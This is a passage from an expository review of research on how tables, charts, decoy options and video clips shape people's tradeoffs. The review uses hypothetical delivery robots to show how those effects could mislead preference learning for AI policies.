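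The robots can illustrate how such a measure works. Suppose an owner's ratings translate into weights of 0.6 for deliveries, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for battery changes. Multiplying each rescaled score by its weight and adding up gives

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62

B: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.55

D scores about 0.61 and E 0.58, while F and G score less than B. By this standard, A is the right choice and B is the fourth-best of the six policies.

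The owner could get the same low score for any of three reasons. They may have misread the chart, which the measure is meant to detect. They may have decided, after seeing the real options, that two near misses an hour was too many, although they had rated deliveries as more important when asked in the abstract. Or the weights may be wrong, if the owner gave the ratings without knowing the range of the candidates' scores.

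The opposite error is also possible. If people rate the attributes after using the chart, the chart may have influenced both the ratings and the choice. One group could favour deliveries in both and another safety in both, and the two groups would score as equally accurate. The measure is therefore a poor test of whether display format changes exchange rates, because it scores agreement between the ratings and the choice, whichever tradeoff they reflect.

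Dimara and colleagues found the three displays comparable on most measures, with a slight advantage for tables, which let people decide faster. They suggested using decision time to choose between displays when accuracy is similar. They also found signs that indirect measures of a person's confidence in a choice distinguish between displays better than direct ones, and they called for more sensitive measures.

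Cibulski and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered follow-up with 548 participants, reported in *Evaluating Visual Decision Support*. One group repeated the earlier comparison of parallel coordinates and tables, with the same simple way of reporting preferences. The result was again inconclusive, with similar performance for both displays. Two other groups reported their preferences in more detail, one through a more detailed method than the other. Such a method might, for example, let an owner say that going from two near misses to one matters more than going from one to none. The first increase in detail may have made the measure better at detecting differences between the displays, but the second brought no clear further benefit. Some of the earlier similarity between the displays may therefore have come from a measure that was too coarse. Neither experiment is evidence that people make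 the same tradeoffs with both displays.

Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, compared scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts. They asked participants to select the "optimal option", varied the number of options and objectives, and measured accuracy by both rank and score. The two measures can differ considerably. In the robot example, the owner who picked B chose only the fourth-ranked option, but its score of 0.55 was 89% of the best possible score, 0.62. People were faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. Frequent users of charts did better than others.

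Their most useful finding for preference learning is that people may consider only a limited number of objectives, although the evidence on complexity was mixed. If a user looks at only four of eight objectives, their choices will suggest that they would give up nothing for the other four, which a learner could mistake for indifference. The chart might also influence which four they look at, for instance through the order of the axes. Two displays could therefore lead users to overlook different objectives even if their average accuracy scores were the same.

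Another approach is to test whether people understand the available tradeoffs. Maimon (2013) treated this understanding as a stand-in for sensible decisions and found parallel coordinates more effective than a plain table. The experiment with holiday packages found a slight advantage for tables, but it measured something different. The number of extra near misses that come with E's extra delivery is a fact about the robots, which a chart can show well or badly. The number an owner would accept for that delivery is their exchange rate. An owner could learn the fact perfectly from either display and still state a different exchange rate.

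In *Visual Analysis for Multi-Attribute Choice*, a doctoral thesis on software for such choices, Cibulski (2024) also takes the view that people construct preferences while choosing, and adds that they do so as they learn what performance is achievable. If so, a mismatch between earlier ratings and a later choice may mean that the display helped people learn what was achievable.

### Asking for the exchange rate directly

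*The impact of interactive visualization on trade-off-based geospatial decision-making* (Milutinović, Ahonen-Jonnarth and colleagues, 2019) reports a more direct experiment, which asked people for the tradeoff itself, with and without charts. The participants were 30 students who had taken courses in geographic information systems. They looked for the best site for a solar farm in Gävleborg County, Sweden, considering sunlight, slope, and the distances to towns, power lines and main roads.

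Their method builds on a technique called even swaps. For the robots, the owner imagines that policy A had one near miss an hour instead of two, and says how many deliveries they would give up for that improvement. If they answer k, A becomes an imaginary policy with 12 − k deliveries and 1 near miss. B also has 1 near miss, so, leaving the battery aside, the owner only has to compare 12 − k with B's 9 deliveries. The owner's answer is the exchange rate, so we don't need a choice model to infer it.

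The students worked through four such swaps, each with 16 imaginary sites. In the researchers' illustration, someone moves a site from 5,203 metres to 40 metres from a power line and in return accepts a fall in solar radiation from 778 to 665 watts per square metre, or about 22 watts per square metre for each kilometre. Half the students made these decisions with only sliders and text fields. The other half also had a scatterplot, interactive maps and a line chart showing how consistent their answers were.

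The students without charts gave up more on average in all four swaps:

| Improvement | What students gave up for it | Extra amount given up without charts |
|---|---|---|
| Further from towns | Solar radiation | 16% |
| Flatter ground | Closeness to main roads | 23% |
| Closer to main roads | Closeness to power lines | 29% |
| Closer to power lines | Solar radiation | 11% |

The overall difference was 20%. For the robots, a shift of that size would mean that an owner whose k was between 2.5 and 3 with charts would have a k between 3 and 3.6 without them, and would switch from A to B.

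When the researchers ranked the sites by each group's average answers, both groups had the same site at the top, but the other four sites in the top five were all different. The top five lay within about 3 kilometres of one another for the group without charts, while the second-best site for the group with charts was roughly 20 kilometres from the best. The charts would have made no difference to a designer who only wanted the best site, but they would have changed the weights a designer saved for later use.

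The researchers also measured how much the rate of exchange varied between imaginary sites, using an index where 1 means no variation. The index was 3.87 without charts and 2.55 with them. Some variation is reasonable, since a kilometre closer to a power line may be worth more when the line is near. But the group without charts tended to give up oddly large amounts for the smallest improvements, and one of its average answers was inconsistent with the others.

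Erratic answers could explain part of the 20% difference. Answers on the slider can't go below zero, so erratic ones have more room to raise an average than to lower it. The last swap is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because the group without charts gave up 11% more there even though its answers varied less than the other group's.

Milutinović and colleagues suggest that the charts affected a known bias, scale compatibility, in which people give extra weight to the objective they are answering in. An owner who answers in deliveries, for example, would be reluctant to give them up and so would report a lower k. The students with charts gave up less of the objective they were answering in, which suggests that the charts strengthened the bias. The researchers say that this needs a larger study, and that they could not test another possible explanation, people's tendency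 to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The statistical test compared the groups' average answers to each swap, and all 16 averages for a group came from the same 15 people. A couple of unusually generous students could have raised most of them, so the test does not establish that another 30 students would differ in the same way. The charts also showed students where the sites were and how each trade moved the real alternatives, while students without charts saw only the imaginary ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of this extra information from the effect of a change in attention.

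The same paper describes an experiment by Arciniegas, Janssen and Rietveld that did compare several displays. They showed the tradeoffs between objectives as colours on several maps, numbers on one map or letters on one map, and the results suggested that presentation affected the outcome. They judged participants against a weighted sum that used experts' weights, so participants who departed from it might have been misled by the map or might have disagreed with the experts.

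Users who are given several charts may rely on only one. Milutinović and colleagues interviewed five experts who had tried both versions of the solar farm software, and each had concentrated on one chart and largely ignored the other two. The two solar energy experts used the maps, while the other three, from decision analysis and geographic information systems, mostly used the line chart. All five said the charts had influenced their tradeoffs, mainly by helping them avoid inconsistency. The researchers warn that people may start adjusting their answers to make them coherent and pay less attention to whether the answers reflect what they know and want.

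## Bar charts, scatterplots and the pull of an inferior third option

Nobody has a reason to pick a policy that is plainly worse than another on the screen, but showing it can change how people choose between the better ones. Suppose an owner is deciding between robot A (12 deliveries and 2 near misses an hour) and robot B (9 deliveries and 1 near miss), and the screen also shows robot H (11 deliveries and 2.2 near misses). A dominates H because it is better on both objectives, but B does not, because H makes more deliveries than B. In many experiments, adding an option like H has made people more likely to choose the option in A's position. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, or attraction effect, and they call H the decoy, A the target and B the competitor. A decoy with 8 deliveries and 1.1 near misses would make B the target instead.

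The effect would mislead a preference learner. In the usual extension of the choice model to three options, the odds of A against B depend only on those two policies, so adding H should reduce both shares by the same proportion. If H raises A's share relative to B's, the learner can only account for the change by lowering its estimate of the user's exchange rate k, in deliveries per near miss.

Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, divide the explanations into two groups. The first is that the decoy may change how important each attribute seems. When two robots on the screen make many deliveries, deliveries may seem to matter more, so k really does fall while the user is looking. The second is that the decoy may make a hard choice easier, because A is better than H, which is easy to see and to justify to others. The user may then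 not have weighed deliveries against near misses at all, and the k that the learner infers doesn't describe anything. Both explanations require the user to notice that A beats H, so a display that makes this easier to see could strengthen the effect.

### Five formats, with and without a decoy

Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects*, tested whether charts could weaken the decoy effect. They analysed choices from nearly 470 people online, after dropping 107 who failed a check with an obvious answer. Each person saw one format, either with or without decoys, and chose a magazine subscription, a video streaming service, a coffee gift card and a phone data plan. For the magazine, the competitor was 21 issues for $59, the target was 52 issues for $125, and the decoy was 42 issues for the same $125.

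The formats were a table, a scatterplot, parallel coordinates and two bar charts. The one-sided chart drew price and quantity in the same direction from a shared baseline, and the two-sided chart drew them in opposite directions from a central axis.

Across all formats, the target's share rose from 53.8% without the decoy to 64.8% with it, leaving out people who chose the decoy itself. The results for each format, calculated in the same way, were:

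| Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Rise in points | p-value | Chose the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 54.7% | 75.8% | 21 | below 0.001 | 10.5% |
| Scatterplot | 48.4% | 60.5% | 12 | 0.020 | 14.6% |
| Parallel coordinates | 49.5% | 60.4% | 11 | 0.039 | 4.0% |
| One-sided bars | 55.7% | 64.9% | 9 | 0.077 | 7.4% |
| Two-sided bars | 57.7% | 62.0% | 4 | 0.390 | 9.8% |

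The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the decoy had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The decoy had a significant effect in the first three formats but not in either bar chart. Jeong and colleagues conclude that bar charts help people resist the decoy.

Their explanation is that bars let people judge unit price by eye. Participants most often described working out the price per issue, and one reported dividing the blue part of the chart by the orange part. People who find this arithmetic too hard in a table may rely on the target being better than the decoy, whereas with bars they can compare lengths.

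In all four scenarios the target had the lowest unit price. The magazine target, for example, cost about $2.40 an issue, against $2.81 for the competitor and $2.98 for the decoy. On this account, bars make unit prices easy to see, so they should have led more people to choose the target even without a decoy. The target's share was higher with bars than with the table, but only by one to three points. It is also odd to describe the bars as protecting people from a mistake, because the group that chose best by unit price was the one that saw the table with the decoy. Someone who only wants a few issues may sensibly ignore unit price, but then making it easier to see doesn't help them.

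### Significant in one format and not in another

The conclusion about bar charts has a more basic problem, which is that Jeong and colleagues tested each format separately and never tested whether the formats differed from one another. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, warn against this kind of comparison. A later post on Gelman's blog, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives an extreme example. An estimate with p = 0.005 is only about 1.5 standard errors further from zero than one with p = 0.2, even though the first looks very strong and the second looks like nothing. (A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment.) The difference between two estimates is less certain than either one, so two identical experiments could easily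 produce both results by chance.

In Jeong's data, the decoy has a significant effect with the scatterplot but not with the one-sided bar chart, although the rises are similar, at 12 and 9 points. Each combination of format and decoy had only 43 to 52 people, or roughly 190 choices. Even if those choices were independent, the three-point difference between the rises would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it is almost no evidence about which format is more vulnerable.

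The table and the two-sided bars are further apart, by 17 points, again with a standard error of about 7. That would be significant as a single planned comparison, but these are the largest and smallest of five effects, and some gap between the extremes is likely even if all the formats have the same effect. A test of whether all five rises could be equal gives a p-value of about 0.2. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since each person made four choices.

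The same problem affects the scenarios. Jeong and colleagues report no decoy effect for the phone plan and suggest that many people had firm views about how much data they needed. The target's share rose by 7 points there and by 9 points for video streaming, where they count the decoy as a success.

The scatterplot did stand out for how many people chose the decoy (14.6%), which was worse than the target for the same price. Some participants complained that the diagram made no sense to them. The format may have made choices noisier, and excluding the people who chose the decoy from the calculation hides some of that noise.

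### A direct comparison of bars and numbers

Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, had a much larger sample and did test the difference. In a registered report, a journal accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data. About 2,000 of their 2,293 participants chose between a target, a competitor and a decoy for six products, once with numbers and once with bar graphs. The decoy favoured each main option equally often, so without a decoy effect, people who chose one of the main options would have picked the target half the time. They picked it 62.3% of the time with numbers and 58.2% with bars, a statistically significant difference.

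Bar charts therefore seem to weaken the decoy effect by about a third. Jeong and colleagues could have missed the weaker effect because their experiment was too small. If a decoy raises the target's share by about 8 points in bar charts, an experiment of that size would fail to reach significance about two times in three.

Even this difference may depend on the products. For highlighters and paper towels, which the researchers took from an earlier experiment, the target's share was 66.1% with numbers and 60.9% with bars. For apartments, laptops and cars, it was 58.6% and 56.8%, and their exploratory analysis found no reliable difference between formats. The first group's attributes were in different units, such as grams and millilitres, while the second group's were ratings on a common scale. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a common scale, like bars, lets people compare one attribute with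 another, and that this weakens the decoy. If so, switching to bars would make little difference when the designer has already rescaled the value vectors to run from 0 to 1.

The order of the options mattered more than the choice between numbers and bars. The target did best, at 66.1%, when it stood between the decoy and the competitor with the decoy first. It did worst, at about 57%, when the competitor separated it from the decoy. This supports an explanation based on attention, because moving an option along a row gives no new information about it. An experiment comparing a table with a scatterplot therefore changes the positions of the options as well as the format, since a designer can reorder the rows of a table but the scores determine where the dots go.

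### Scatterplots with three points and with twenty

Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic had already compared tables and scatterplots, using 305 people who chose between gyms that differed in cleanliness and variety of machines. In the table, a decoy near the more varied gym raised that gym's share by 20 points, but a decoy near the cleaner gym lowered that gym's share by 6. In the scatterplot, decoys raised the more varied gym's share by 3 points and the cleaner gym's by 18. Adding the two effects gives 14 points for the table and 21 for the scatterplot, the opposite order from Jeong's results. The estimates are too uncertain to show which format had the stronger decoy effect, but the scatterplot clearly did not prevent the effect.

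Their second experiment is closer to a screen full of policies. The 73 participants chose lottery tickets from scatterplots in which one ticket offered a better chance of winning and another a bigger prize. Every other ticket was inferior to at least one of these, and 10 to 20 decoys clustered near one of them. Each participant saw the same pair of good tickets twice, with the decoys near a different ticket each time. Leaving out the few cases where someone chose an inferior ticket, the pairs of answers were:

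| Answers to the same pair | Share |
|---|---|
| Better chance of winning both times | 59% |
| Bigger prize both times | 10% |
| The ticket near the decoys both times | 23% |
| The ticket away from the decoys both times | 8% |

The last two rows help to separate the decoy effect from random switching, which would have moved people towards the decoys about as often as away from them. Participants moved towards the decoys nearly three times as often as away. The average shift was 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 22. This overstates the effect on a typical user, because the researchers excluded people who always took the better chance of winning. Counting those people as unaffected would lower the average to about 10 points.

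The decoys could have given participants relevant information. A property investor who sees many inferior houses of one type, for example, might infer that there is a large market for it. But when the researchers asked participants why there were more tickets in one area, only 9 of 65 gave a relevant explanation, and only 4 of those said they had thought of it while choosing. The decoys therefore seem more likely to have changed what participants paid attention to than what they inferred, perhaps partly because a cluster of dots draws the eye.

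### Outlining the good options, or deleting the bad ones

*Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with the same lottery task, tested two remedies. The first put an orange outline around the tickets on the Pareto front. The average shift towards the decoys was 5 points with the outline and 11 without it. The 6-point difference had a confidence interval from −1 to 12, so the outline probably helped but may have done nothing.

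In the second remedy, people had to delete every ticket they didn't want until one remained. Their shift was 1.3 points, compared with 8 for people who clicked on their choice. For this remedy, the researchers estimated the difference directly, at 7 points with an interval from 2 to 11, which is much better evidence than a significant shift in one group and a nonsignificant shift in the other.

The whole task took about 14 minutes with deletion instead of six and a half, and the extra time to think might explain some of the benefit. In 30% of trials, participants deleted one of the two good tickets near the start, before clearing away the decoys, which suggests that they had already made up their minds. A designer could offer deletion as an option, but few users would tolerate it as the only way to choose.

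### Policies that are nearly dominated

Showing only the Pareto front would be simpler, since it automatically hides dominated policies, but Dimara and colleagues object that this assumes the objectives cover everything the user cares about. If Robot H is quieter than A but noise is not among the objectives, for example, the system would hide a policy that some owners would prefer.

Keeping only the Pareto front also doesn't remove policies that are almost dominated. Suppose robot N makes 11 deliveries with 1.95 near misses. It has slightly fewer near misses than A, so it stays on the screen beside A and B. Like the earlier policy C, N is never the best of the three at a fixed exchange rate, since it beats A only if k is above 20 and B only if k is below about 2.1. Most users would probably see it as a worse version of A. It could then work as a decoy, but this is an extrapolation because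 the decoys in these experiments were strictly worse than the target.

Chance may determine whether N appears at all. The system estimates near-miss rates from rollouts, and 100 hours of rollouts would give A's rate with a standard error of about 0.14. If both robots ran for 100 hours, N would have fewer recorded near misses than A only about 60% of the time. Otherwise, the system would classify N as dominated and hide it. Two owners with the same preferences could therefore see different screens and give different answers.

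A designer could also hide any policy that isn't the best at any fixed exchange rate. This would remove N, but also balanced policies like C, which some users prefer. The designer could instead hide a policy when its only advantage is smaller than some tolerance, such as 0.1 near misses an hour, but would then be deciding for the user that a difference of that size doesn't matter.

Decoys are less certain to work in video. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, point out that people shopping for a television look at the pictures on the screens instead of comparing quality ratings. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less stylized options, and could not replicate any of them. In their gambling task, a decoy nearly doubled the target's share when the odds were given as numbers but had no effect when a wheel showed them. Other researchers have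 disputed their replications, and Dimara's scatterplots show that the effect doesn't require a table of numbers. Still, a user watching short clips of A and H would have trouble seeing that H makes one fewer delivery an hour and has slightly more near misses, and if they can't tell that A is better than H, adding H gives them no reason to choose A.

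## Stated odds and watched outcomes: how rare failures gain or lose weight

A value vector gives a policy's average scores, while a video shows one run at a time, so they can leave very different impressions of a rare failure. Suppose one delivery robot scrapes walls and does $3 of damage every day. Another does no damage on nine days out of ten and $32 on the tenth. A table would list their average daily damage as $3.00 and $3.20, which makes the first robot look slightly better. A designer could instead state the odds ("a 10% chance of $32 of damage") or play recordings of a few days, most of which would show the second robot doing no damage.

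For two decades, psychologists have compared choices based on stated odds with choices made after sampling outcomes, using gambles rather than robots. They call the first kind decisions from description and the second decisions from experience. People often treat rare events differently in the two cases, which researchers call the description-experience gap.

### Six gambles, described or sampled

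*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses vaccination to illustrate the gap. Parents who read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after vaccination may worry more than a doctor who has vaccinated many children and never seen a seizure.

Their experiment used six pairs of gambles and 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the outcomes and odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each student faced three pairs, so 25 students in each group saw each pair. In the table, the first option always contains the rare event, an outcome with a probability of 20% or less.

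| First option | Second option | Rare event | Chose first option after reading odds | Chose first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance to win 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance to win 4 | 25% chance to win 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance to lose 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance to lose 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
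| 10% chance to win 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance to win 32 | 25% chance to win 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

In the third pair, which has the same numbers as the two robots, twice as many students risked the big loss after sampling as after reading the odds. In every pair, the students who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less, whether it was good or bad. The average difference was 36 percentage points, and only the difference in the second pair could easily have been due to chance.

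The students clicked a median of only 15 times per pair, or about seven times per button. In the fifth pair, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize of 32. The students' choices followed what they had seen. They took a gamble with a rare bad outcome 92% of the time when they had seen that outcome less often than its odds implied, compared with 50% when they had seen it at least as often as expected.

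Recent clicks seemed to matter more than early ones. The average outcomes in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Relying on recent clicks would weaken the influence of rare events even in a large sample, since a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes someone sees.

### A smaller gap in a larger body of evidence

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. Both are much smaller than the gap in the original experiment.

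The gap also depended on the options. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and about 7.5 points when both options were risky. If both options contain rare events, their effects can partly cancel. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for robots, because most policies fail occasionally. In choices with a safe option, rarer events produced a larger gap.

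Small samples were common throughout this research. When people chose how much to sample, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of cases. Higher stakes can lead people to sample more. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues list, paying people ten times as much raised the number of draws from 11 to 33. The owner of a fleet might also watch more clips than a student who stands to win only cents.

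### Different odds, or the same odds weighed differently

Hertwig and colleagues concluded that decisions from experience needed their own theory. Prospect theory, the leading account of risky choice, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, but the students who sampled outcomes seemed to give them too little.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that these students had seen different odds. If 100 people each click eight times on the gamble with a 2.5% chance of winning 32, about 82 of them will see only zeros, so they can't be giving too little weight to a prize they don't know exists.

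Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data to test this. When they used the true odds, prospect theory correctly predicted 27% of the choices made after sampling. When they used the frequencies each student had actually seen, it predicted 69%, slightly more than the 63% for students who had read the odds. They also repeated the sampling task with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, so poor memory was not the main problem.

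The 69% figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost any theory would predict many of the choices. For example, someone who has seen only zeros from one button and only threes from the other will choose the threes. The reanalysis is good evidence that sampling error caused much of the gap, but weaker evidence that students gave extra weight to the rare events they did see.

A better test gives people the same sample in different formats. Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008), in *Biased samples not mode of presentation*, had some participants sample gambles freely, then showed others those same samples, either as a description or as a sequence of outcomes. The format made almost no difference across 240 participants and 12 pairs of gambles.

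Other experiments, however, found a gap even after reducing or removing sampling error. Wulff and colleagues list studies that did this, for instance by requiring 100 draws, and the gaps ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, with an average of 14.8. They also searched their own data for cases where the observed frequency happened to be close to the true probability, and a gap remained in five of the six pairs of gambles with enough cases to analyse. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) found that the gap persisted even when people sampled the entire set of outcomes.

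Most choices in experiments that controlled the sample included a safe option, so their average gap of 14.8 points is more fairly compared with the 20-point gap for choices of that kind than with the smaller overall gap. This comparison suggests that sampling error does matter. Wulff and colleagues consider small samples the largest single cause, but they warn that some methods for equalising samples changed the task in other ways.

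Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate the causes in one experiment with 198 people. Some read the percentages of two colours in a deck of cards. Others turned over all 40 cards, with or without a record on the screen, and some of those with a record did not know they had seen the whole deck. A final group saw only 18 cards. Seeing too few examples of the rare colour was the only cause that produced a significant gap by itself. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed modest effects of memory or uncertainty. A further analysis suggested that a smaller gap might exist even without sampling error.

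Even a perfectly representative sample gives less exact information than a stated probability, because one success in five draws is compatible with many underlying rates besides 20%. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, therefore had participants either sample outcomes themselves, read a record of somebody else's sample, or read stated probabilities equal to the frequencies in such a sample. About a third of the gap between stated probabilities and personal sampling lay between the stated probabilities and the written record. The other two thirds lay between reading a record and doing the sampling, although that part was not quite statistically significant.

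They also estimated how much weight people gave each probability p, using a standard formula from prospect theory:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people weight probabilities accurately. If it is lower, they give small probabilities too much weight, and if it is higher, too little. Putting a 5% risk into the formula with their estimates gives:

| Format | Estimated γ | Weight given to a 5% risk |
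|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.78 | 9% |
| Written record of a sample | 0.94 | 6% |
| Own sample | 1.22 | 3% |

A threefold difference in weight would matter a great deal to a preference learner, but the margins of error for these estimates overlap. The wider literature is also divided. In Wulff and colleagues' review, 12 analyses found that people gave rare events too little weight after sampling, and 14 found that they gave them too much.

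The weight may also depend on how the person learned about the other option. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) found clear differences between people who read about both options and people who sampled both. But when one option was described and the other sampled, people weighted both options' probabilities in the same way. If this applies to robots, showing figures for one policy and clips for another might not add much distortion, although the clips could still miss a rare failure.

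The evidence on recent outcomes is clearer. Wulff and colleagues found that recent outcomes had extra influence only when people decided when to stop sampling, and Rakow and colleagues found no such effect when people passively watched outcomes. The order of clips may therefore matter little in a fixed playlist, but more in an interface where the user keeps clicking for another clip.

### Five clips of a robot that nearly crashes in 1 run in 20

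None of these experiments used robot videos, so applying their results to candidate policies is an inference. The arithmetic of sampling applies exactly, but we are assuming that viewers respond to the clips as participants did in the experiments.

Suppose robot J nearly crashes in 1 run in 20, and the user watches five randomly chosen clips, each showing a whole run. The probability that none contains a near crash is

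0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a robot nearly crashes in 5% of runs and each user watches five randomly chosen clips, 77% of users would see no near crash. The other 23% would see at least one, which is a rate of 20% or more and at least four times the true rate. The observed rate would be correct when averaged over many users, but no individual user could see a rate of 5% with fewer than 20 clips. Even with 20 clips, 36% of users would see no near crash. A designer would need to show each user 59 clips to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

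Comparing two robots is harder still. Suppose robot L nearly crashes in only 1 run in 100, and the user watches five clips of each:

| What the user sees | Probability |
|---|---|
| No near crash from either robot | 74% |
| Near crashes only from J | 22% |
| Near crashes only from L | 4% |
| Near crashes from both | 1% |

Suppose J makes one more delivery per run than L, and let k be the user's exchange rate in deliveries per near crash. J also has 0.04 more near crashes per run, so the break-even value of k is 1 / 0.04 = 25. A user who knew the averages should choose J if k is below 25 and L if it is above. A user who treats the rates in five clips as the true averages will choose J unless they see more near crashes from J than from L. If they see one from J and none from L, the apparent difference is 0.2 per run, and they will choose L if k is above 5.

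So a user with k = 10 and a user with k = 100 would behave identically, each choosing J about 78% of the time, depending on which clips they saw. A learner that used the value vectors to interpret most of their answers would take those answers as evidence that k is below 25, which is badly wrong for the second user. That user has different information from the learner, but their exchange rate hasn't changed and they may not be answering carelessly.

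The learner could avoid this error by using the events in the clips instead of the averages. Choosing J after ten uneventful clips would then provide no evidence about k, and choosing L after one near crash from J would show only that k is above 5. The answers would no longer be misleading, though many would be nearly useless for estimating k.

The same distinction affects estimates of choice noise. Wulff and colleagues found that people chose the option with the better observed average about 89% of the time when their samples had missed a possible outcome, compared with 66% when they had seen every outcome. A learner that compared these choices with the true averages could mistake them for noise, even though they closely follow the sample.

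Careful users wouldn't conclude from five uneventful clips that J never nearly crashes. Klingebiel and Zhu show how to estimate a rate from a sample, assuming at first that every possible rate is equally likely. Their method gives an expected rate of 1 in 7 after five clips without a near crash, and a 74% probability that the true rate is above 5%. The initial assumption is too pessimistic for most robots, but the calculation shows that five clips can rule out very little.

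Robot owners also know that robots can crash, whereas the students clicking on unlabelled buttons didn't know which outcomes were possible. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, argue that much of the gap comes from this kind of ignorance. The gap could therefore be smaller for robots than for gambles.

Letting users decide how many clips to watch can also inflate their estimates of rare failures. Suppose they watch J until they see a near crash, then estimate the rate as one divided by the number of clips watched. Someone who stops after the second clip gets 50%, and someone who stops after the fortieth gets 2.5%. The average estimate would be about 16%, roughly three times the true rate.

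### Random, typical and highlight clips

Designers can choose clips at random, or they can show typical runs, such as those with scores closest to the median, or highlights, meaning the most eventful runs. Each method makes the same policies appear to have different risks. The table assumes that the recorded runs contain exactly the expected number of near crashes.

| How the designer chooses five clips | Apparent risk for J | Apparent risk for L |
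|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% for 77% of users, at least 20% for the rest | 0% for 95% of users, at least 20% for the rest |
| Typical runs | 0% | 0% |
| Highlights from 100 runs of each | 100% | 20% |
| Highlights from 500 runs of each | 100% | 100% |

Typical clips remove luck, since every user sees the same thing, but they also hide any failure that happens in few runs. They may work for showing how smoothly a robot usually moves, or other behaviour that scores don't record, but they can't help a user decide how much rare danger to accept.

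Highlights have the opposite problem, because the apparent risk depends on how many runs the designer searched. With 500 runs of each robot, both have enough near crashes to fill all five clips, so the safer robot looks just as dangerous. If one robot has been tested more, it may look worse because there is more footage of it. But highlights do show users what a near crash looks like, which most would never learn from five random clips.

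A near crash may also be more memorable than other rare events. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues tested this in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023), where 250 students repeatedly chose between doors that won or lost them points. One group chose between a sure loss of 4 points and a door with a 10% chance of losing 40, and picked the risky door 79% of the time. The other group chose between a sure gain of 36 points and a door that usually won 40 but had a 10% chance of winning nothing, and picked the risky door 91% of the time. The rare bad outcome was equally likely in both groups, but only the loss of 40 was also the worst result in the game.

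Students seemed to give the rare event more weight when it was extreme, but they still behaved as if it happened less often than it did. They had seen the results of both doors after every choice, over hundreds of trials, so nearly all of them must have known about the big loss. A user who watches many runs might likewise remember the near crashes well and still give them too little weight. Watching five highlights would probably have a different effect, because the user would see no uneventful runs alongside them.

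The designer could instead match the proportions, showing 19 ordinary runs of J and one near crash, so that every user sees the correct rate. But L would need 100 clips, which at two minutes each would take more than three hours to watch. A shorter version could show one clip of each kind and state how often such runs occur. The user would then know both the odds and what a failure looks like, but stated odds may again lead users to give small probabilities too much weight.

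## Policies that score alike and behave differently

Even a user who knows the true odds of every failure may change their mind after watching a video, because it shows how a policy gets its scores. Suppose robot P makes 10.1 deliveries an hour with 1.21 near misses, and robot Q makes 10 deliveries with 1.2 near misses. A table of these scores gives the user almost no reason to prefer either robot. If videos then show that P cuts through a school playground while Q keeps to the main road, the user may have a strong preference.

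Mone and colleagues, who object to showing people only value vectors, have developed a way to find such pairs automatically.

### A submarine that steers left or right

Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test for multi-objective learning, illustrates the problem. A submarine moves one square at a time across a grid and has two objectives: finding valuable treasure and reaching it quickly. In one version, called Left-Right, treasures lie on both sides of the starting point. Two policies can be neighbours on the Pareto front, with nearly the same treasure and time, while one steers left and the other right. In another version, called Smooth, the treasures lie along a descending curve, so getting a slightly better treasure always means going slightly further along much the same route.

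Comparing how two robots walk is harder than telling left from right on a grid, so the researchers use a general measure of behaviour. They record 50 rollouts of each policy. A neural network called an encoder turns each rollout into three numbers, using the situations the policy encountered and the actions it took but not the rewards. The encoder is trained to place similar rollouts close together. Averaging the 50 results gives each policy a position in a "behaviour space", in addition to its position by score.

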